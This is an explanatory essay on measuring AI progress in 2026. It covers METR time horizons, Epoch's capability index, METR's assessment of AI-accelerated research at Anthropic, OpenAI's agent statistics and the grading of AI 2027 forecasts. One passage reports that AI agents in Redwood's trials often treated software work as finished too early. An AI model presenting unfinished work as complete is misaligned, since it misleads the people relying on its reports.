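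METR needs tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to estimate the model's horizon. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could show the limit of its ability. Only 31 tasks lasted eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than 12 times the bottom, which is 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress if the doubling time is four months. The bottom is the same as METR's central estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve, so when few tasks are near a model's limit, the result depends heavily on which ones are drawn. METR's David Rein called the measurement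 "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

Statistical choices also affect estimates of long time horizons more than short ones. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction equals more than five weeks of progress. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

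The measurements are noisy, but they are still evidence that models improved quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecasts for software much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

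On 20 November, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. That is evidence against a plateau, but it doesn't show acceleration, which would mean a rising growth rate.

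### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index depends less on any one set of tasks. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a spring 2026 essay by Todd. Different models have taken different tests, so averaging their scores would favor models that took easy ones. Epoch instead uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different exams.

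The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has 88%. A computer searches for the values that best match all the recorded answers. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

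An index built this way can cover a wide range of ability because researchers can add harder tests to the old ones. Its drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that a point doesn't correspond to anything outside the index, whereas an hour of human work is easy to understand. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point increase corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Forecasters use this rule to guess the horizons of models that METR's tasks can't measure, but this assumes that the relationship holds beyond the models they used to derive it.

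### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch tested four measures for acceleration: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Steady progress on each measure appears as a straight line when plotted over time.

Epoch tried eight trend shapes on each measure. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line with a break, and separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and other models. The other five curved upwards, some gently. The most extreme reached infinity on a finite date, as does the *AI 2027* curve in which doublings keep getting faster.

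A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch therefore tested how well each shape predicted later data. For its own index, it first fitted the shapes to models released up to June 2024 and measured their errors over the next six months. It then added one more model, refitted the shapes, and repeated the process through the end of the data. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress, and the main conclusions held in all four.

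On three of the four measures, there was strong evidence that acceleration fit the data better than a single straight-line trend from 2023 onwards. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen over time did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data couldn't show whether growth had moved to a new steady pace or was still speeding up.

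WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and can't use outside tools. AI companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The other three measures all draw heavily on programming and mathematics, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be. Companies have worked especially hard on these subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers. This allows them to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch warned that abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

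### A faster slope or a one-off jump

Reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and a faster growth rate, which have very different consequences. Suppose a horizon doubles every seven months, and a new training method also quadruples it once. Over two years that include the jump, the horizon goes through 3.4 ordinary doublings and two extra ones, so the average doubling time is 4.4 months. Over four years the average is 5.4 months, and over longer periods it moves back towards seven. Someone who extrapolated the 4.4-month pace from the first two years would forecast far too much progress.

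*METR Time Horizons*, a post from February 2026, forecasts that the faster growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning used to take up a small share of companies' computing power, so companies could increase the amount they used for it much faster than their total. Once it takes up a large share, that amount can grow only about as fast as the total. Even so, two years of doubling every three and a half months would make horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months.

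Readers of the post pointed out that the 80% horizon looked more like a jump than the 50% horizon did. The 80% horizon barely grew for a while after GPT-4, rose quickly as reinforcement learning expanded, and seemed to return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Opus 4.6 was close to that slower trend at 80%, but its 50% horizon was far above those of earlier models. The two horizons had previously grown together, so some of the rise at 50% may have been noise.

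Mythos Preview then tested this. Todd estimated that it should have an 80% horizon of about six hours, compared with one hour for Opus 4.6, and said this was the number to watch. METR's chart showed four hours, according to Naam. That was less than Todd expected but still two doublings above Opus 4.6, which was released only two months earlier. Todd had said a strong Mythos result could be explained by chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that make long tasks easier, or AI speeding up Anthropic's research, and he thought the first two most likely. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model, and a company can't keep increasing model size that much every two months.

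Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone can be read as showing one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The evidence for a lasting change comes largely from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic's internal version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

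### Tasks that AI can check for itself

A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, with more than 100 times longer also plausible. The researcher who wrote it had expected them to be four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons seemed to be two or three times shorter than METR's. The table applies these factors to the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

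| Kind of task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Typical work inside an AI company | 4–6 hours |
| METR's tasks | 12 hours |
| Easily checked software, 20 times longer | 240 hours (six working weeks) |
| Easily checked software, 100 times longer | 1,200 hours (seven working months) |

Going from four hours to 240 takes almost six doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of task makes as much difference as about two years of progress.

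When results are easy to check, companies can train models on the task more easily, and the AI can correct itself as it works. It writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project. In Redwood's trials on two software projects that would take people between three and 30 years, AI did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work after a person had spent an hour or two writing guidance. The code was poor, and the AI often treated the work as finished too early. On a difficult AI research task that was also easy to check, it made only a few days to just over a week of progress, mainly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

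Redwood thinks growth on easily checked software tasks is already faster than exponential, because an AI that can notice and repair all its mistakes could in principle finish a task of any length. A reader of Todd's essay objected to this kind of argument, arguing that a junior programmer who can finish projects lasting several weeks can't necessarily plan and lead one lasting several years. Longer projects may require different skills as well as more persistence, and a test suite only helps with mistakes it can detect.

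METR's tasks fall between these extremes. Programs can score them, but the AI can't always check its own answer while working. The tasks are still tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that they involve no other people or AI agents to work with or compete against, that few require careful use of limited resources, and that mistakes rarely do lasting harm. METR acknowledges these differences and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

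OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks inside the company rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every five months. This calculation is rough, with only two points for each month, but it suggests rapid growth from a much lower level than METR's tasks imply. Naam put OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than an estimate converted from index scores. Part of that gap arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects well, while METR times people new to the work.

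METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Redwood had likewise found that AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. The second stage of the AI Futures Model depends on this kind of judgement, so the superhuman AI researcher could still be some way off even if the horizon on programming tasks rises fast.

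## How much AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies

Benchmarks measure what finished models can do, but not how much those models help to build the next ones. In *AI 2027*, most progress after early 2027 depends on that help. Outsiders learn about it mainly from the AI companies. The most detailed outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

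### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to the passages that Zvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency gains, headcount, the amount of code written by staff, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which left out some especially sensitive topics. Anthropic turned down a few of their data requests. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, but that AI companies give it free use of their models.

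The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that the scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6 had risen by 13.6 points a year. If that was roughly the old pace, the new one is about 26 points a year, with an interval of 20 to 38.

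Much of this evidence comes from three models that Anthropic hasn't released, which finished training between July and October. An earlier calculation, in the technical report for the model Haiku 5.5, lacked the newest of them and gave a factor of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and other benchmarks, and with certain models left out. Almost every version came out near two, says Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

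Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the index scores support a smaller number. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord still finds that progress has sped up by a factor of about 1.4, or 40%. Anthropic's figures from the spring give this some support. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the older trend, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace, while Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that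 Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict Ord's reading of the public numbers.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past, and METR says its estimate could be too high partly because Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI had found a much steeper trend for reasoning models than for other models across the industry, so a company that benefited from reasoning models late would seem to accelerate late. If 17 points a year would have been a normal pace before October 2025, 26 points a year is only 1.5 times as fast. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of this against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

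Most tasks in the index are also easy to grade, and METR is less sure that broader, vaguer work has sped up as much. But the index could instead understate the speedup. Rodriguez notes METR's point that scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't begun rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

These factors matter for Anthropic's safety rules because the company had promised stricter security and monitoring by the time its AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's estimate was too uncertain to tell whether the true figure was above or below two. Anthropic has since stated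 in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

### Ruling out compute, and the figure of 80%

METR's researchers had reason to doubt they would find a large acceleration, given diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power. For the overall pace to double, some other input to research would probably have to grow a lot.

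They are confident that training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but growth at a steady rate can't produce an acceleration. Suppose, as the AI Futures Project does, that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of index points. Quadrupling training compute every year then adds the same number of points every year, and a company would have to multiply its compute by 16 every year to double that number. METR saw Anthropic's compute records and found that growth in training compute hadn't sped up.

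On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. This is a company's description of its own work, and it doesn't show that AI accelerated progress, because people can also develop better algorithms.

Several other causes remain possible, such as a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. But a single event like these wouldn't explain why the faster pace has lasted a year, whereas AI's part in the research kept growing.

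The timing fits too, since the trend steepens around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their areas, and one described colleagues giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which worked. According to Anthropic's own numbers, the share of the company's research work that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, still under human supervision. METR weighed this alongside evidence it couldn't publish and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration.

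No published formula produces that number. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and without its help the pace would be 1.2. If the pace rose only to 1.3, the same share would put AI's contribution at 0.24, and if it rose to 3, at 1.6. Uncertainty about the total increase affects AI's contribution more than whether its share is, say, 70% or 90%.

### What readers can't check

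METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its conclusions and to disclose that they rested partly on withheld material.

Readers can therefore argue about the AECI trend, as Ord did, but they can't check how METR divided the credit between AI and other causes. They also can't check its finding that no shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas seemed likely to hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, because, as Zvi notes, Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. Even the full text might not settle the matter. METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

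Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

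### Why twelvefold productivity doesn't mean twelvefold progress

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls in October, staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

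METR (2026) reported in February on trials in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI and others without. In early 2025, AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In a later trial, programmers from the first group took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more, and newly recruited programmers took only 4% less. The real gain by late 2025 was probably larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to be missing from the experiment. Some programmers reported very large gains, but METR had already found such reports unreliable.

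When METR (2026) later surveyed AI users, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trials. Anthropic had also cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which METR (2026) criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called instead for interviews by an outside party, preferably with employees who understand the company's research in detail.

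In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa nevertheless used the figure to argue that AI coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree with this argument, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. A simple version of the argument also assumes that a 1% increase in code raises a researcher's output by a third of 1%, because the rest of the job hasn't changed. Eight times as much code then doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2.

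A second reduction comes between the individual researcher and the company. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and more productive researchers don't bring any with them. Suppose that research speed depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

research speed = √(labour × compute).

If AI makes every researcher four times as productive and compute stays on its old path, research goes twice as fast. Research improves algorithms, but AI progress also comes from larger training runs. If each provides half of progress and training runs keep growing at the same rate as before, overall progress is (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other productivity gains and for the case where algorithms provide 80% of progress.

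| Gain per researcher | Research speed | Overall progress, if algorithms provide half | Overall progress, if algorithms provide 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 3.0 times |

On these assumptions, doubling the pace of progress requires a ninefold gain per researcher if algorithms account for half of progress, and a fivefold gain if they account for 80%. Kaplan's claim about algorithms therefore makes METR's twofold estimate easier to believe, because it lowers the required gain per researcher. But the more experiments depend on compute, the less a company gains from faster researchers alone.

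### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI has published more of its data than Anthropic, but no outsider has examined that data as METR examined Anthropic's. The overall success rates OpenAI published in November 2026 include 46% on tasks of two to four hours, but success varies widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

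OpenAI warned that part of the rise in these rates since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. For example, if agents did only two jobs, monitoring runs and writing serving code, with the success rates above, increasing monitoring from 30% to 60% of the tasks would raise the average success rate from 41% to 57%, even if the agents got no better at either job. Changes in the tasks could also hide improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

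Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at list prices in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In October, the figure was $2,400 a day. Agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without, each person's output is 1.7 times as high. The questions were hypothetical, and the answers came from a different company than the twelvefold estimate. Still, asking people what they would give up seems to produce much smaller estimates of the speedup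 than asking how productive they feel.

OpenAI's gains have been smaller still. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the figures, reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's pace was only 17% faster. The comparison is rough because most of the increase in agent use came after May 2026, too late to have much effect on a trend that starts in August 2025, and because Epoch's figure already includes the faster progress that reasoning models brought. Still, it gives no sign that OpenAI's pace has doubled, as Anthropic's seems to have.

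In its September report, OpenAI said that tasks that are hard to automate could hold research back, because they fill more of the researchers' time as agents take over the easy work. It also said that a shortage of compute could become a bigger constraint once other obstacles are gone.

### Who has the ideas

Agents that only carry out instructions can help a company a lot, but the later stages of an intelligence explosion require AI that also decides what to try. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers who work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) attributed every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they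 described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026). It asked models to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models hadn't seen. The models fell far short.

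The result doesn't conflict much with METR's findings. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. AI can help people test many methods even if it can't invent one. Anthropic's unreleased models may also do better than the ones Epoch tested. Even so, the test is evidence that AI can be good at carrying out experiments without being nearly as good at inventing things.

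### Naam's two objections

Ramez Naam doubts that any of this will lead to runaway progress soon. He first argues that AI is much worse at real research tasks than benchmarks imply, pointing to the 33-fold gap he estimated for OpenAI's internal tasks. Benchmarks also overstate how well AI does ordinary programming. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

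One reply is that a large gap can still close quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 25 months if the horizon on OpenAI's tasks keeps doubling every five months, the rate its figures roughly suggest. That would put AI's ability on real tasks about two years behind the benchmarks. The delay would be longer if AI is improving more slowly on real work, and OpenAI's data cover too short a period to rule that out.

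Another reply is that an unreliable agent can still save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and setting up an agent and checking its result takes 15 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the task by hand whenever it fails, the average time is 0.25 + 0.54 × 3, or just under 1.9 hours, which makes the researcher 1.6 times as fast on such tasks. But if setup and checking take an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours and the agent saves no time. OpenAI's researchers say that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, so Naam's objection holds on some tasks.

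His second argument is that the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is several times too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that new chips and human effort alone would produce one unit of progress a year, and that each unit of progress helps research enough to produce another 0.4 units. Those 0.4 units lead to 0.16 more, and so on, for a total of

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.67 units.

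The feedback loop makes progress two thirds faster than it would otherwise be, but it doesn't cause runaway growth. Progress would fade if chips and human effort stopped growing, because each unit of progress leads to only 0.4 units more. To sustain itself, the loop would have to return at least one unit, two and a half times what it does now.

Under METR's central estimates, Anthropic's pace of progress is 2 with AI's help and would be 1.2 without it, a ratio that happens to be the same 1.67. So AI could have caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace even if the loop is as weak as Naam believes, and METR's finding doesn't prove that a self-sustaining explosion has begun.

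The finding still counts against Naam's position if the loop is getting stronger, and METR saw some signs that growth rates had risen further in recent months. If each unit of progress leads to another 0.7 units, progress is 3.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, and at 0.9 units it is ten times as fast. That number could rise as agents take over more of the research, or fall as companies use up the easy improvements and wait longer for experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, the loop also falls short with Lifland's median values, though only by about a fifth. METR found no obstacle likely to weaken the loop within a year, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

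## Whether events are running ahead of the forecasts or behind them

*AI 2027* gives dated figures for things like benchmark scores and company revenue, so anyone can already check parts of it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a February 2026 review by the story's own forecasters, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace. Nine months later, they thought that AI's speedup of its own development was five months ahead of the story. Both estimates can be true, because the first concerns how far AI had come since April 2025 and the second how fast it was moving by autumn 2026.

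### How the forecasters graded themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as in the story. When a prediction has a date, the multiplier is roughly the time the story allowed divided by the time it actually took.

AI 2027, published in early April 2025, has the leading AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published and reached $500 billion in October, after about six months. Valuations therefore grew at between 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 and 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 times the predicted pace, depending on the day in June. Lifland gave the team's own score as 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

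Other predictions did much better or much worse:

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps the largest training run |
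| AI's speed-up of software research | | 17% of the predicted pace |

The SWE-bench score rose 2.5 points from 72%, instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, when the best model reached 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

Time horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 forecasting model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. They were growing 0.66 times as fast as the steeper curve in a graph the team had published, but that graph contained an error.

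The 17% score is for AI's speed-up of research, which Second Thoughts called the most important part of the forecast because the second half of the story depends on it. Kokotajlo replied that the score made progress look slower than it was. After publication, the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in April 2025, so the whole trend line was lower than in the story, but its slope was similar.

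This can produce a low score even when the speed-up grows as much as predicted. To take invented numbers, suppose the forecasters first thought that AI made research 1.10 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted 1.20 for early 2026, but later decided that the true figures were 1.02 and 1.12. The speed-up grew by 0.10, as predicted, but measured from the original starting point of 1.10 it grew by only 0.02, which gives a score of 20%. Kokotajlo's defence works for the rate of progress, but the lower figures still mean that AI was helping less than in AI 2027.

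The overall grade also depends on how the scores are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the scores within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating all 15 predictions separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and they thought it more important to track what AI could do than how many chips the companies had.

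In July 2026, they added a note that newer data put the pace closer to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them. Part of the rise may be because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 compute predictions. Their biggest error by then was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, since the survey they had chosen showed no change.

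Dividing the story's timings by a pace multiplier also gives new dates. In the story, coding is fully automated about 21 months after publication and superintelligence arrives after about 32, both in 2027. At 65% of that pace, these become 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months and 32 ÷ 0.65 = 49 months, or December 2027 and May 2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved both dates about half a year to a year later, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before. By August, they calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace.

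### The parts of the story without numbers

The story's events are harder to grade than its revenue forecasts, but FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found several close parallels. In the story, a model that OpenBrain trains to write code also becomes good at hacking, and the company later keeps a more advanced model to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The company gave the model to about 40 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. Even so, FutureSearch made its forecast for a superhuman coder only a year earlier, moving it to 2031, because it still expected the obstacles it had listed in 2025 to slow companies down.

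AI 2027 overestimated the leading AI company's advantage. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead in early 2026 at no more than two months. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign of this.

A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* contains two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and a sudden leap afterwards, and that a good record on the first is little evidence for the second. This is a strong objection to using the multiplier to date superintelligence. If AI never becomes good enough at research to start an intelligence explosion, a pace of 75% doesn't mean the explosion will be a few months late. Second Thoughts had argued that people who expect an explosion and people who don't would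 make similar predictions until AI was very advanced. Lifland disagreed, and expected evidence to distinguish between the two views before then. How much AI speeds up research inside the companies is evidence of this kind.

### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its milestones as well as its dates, so each date is meaningful only alongside its milestone. The Automated Coder is the easiest milestone in the table to reach. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is harder, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which the team treats as AGI, is harder still.

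| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Forecast timelines got longer during 2025. In December the new AI Futures Project model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the project now expected superintelligence in 2034, and that Kokotajlo thought things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

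Timelines got shorter again in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, that reduction alone removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from his forecast. Both forecasters also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

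By August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier to account for how closely events had followed *AI 2027*, so the grading had only a small direct effect on his forecast.

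The November revision was much larger. Kokotajlo had expected the Automated Coder to arrive in late 2027, but after the revision he and his colleagues thought the SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive by then.

### Behind on the calendar, ahead on acceleration

The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's study of Anthropic. From METR's estimates (a doubled pace, with AI causing about 80% of the increase), Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. In the story, AI reaches that speedup five months later.

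Events can be behind the story's schedule and still be catching up. Suppose they move at 75% of the story's pace for the 16 months from April 2025 to August 2026. They would then have covered 12 months of the story and be four months late. If they then sped up to one and a half times the story's pace, they would gain half a month every month and catch up in April 2027. Until then, a benchmark result or a valuation would still arrive later than in the story, even though progress was faster than the story's.

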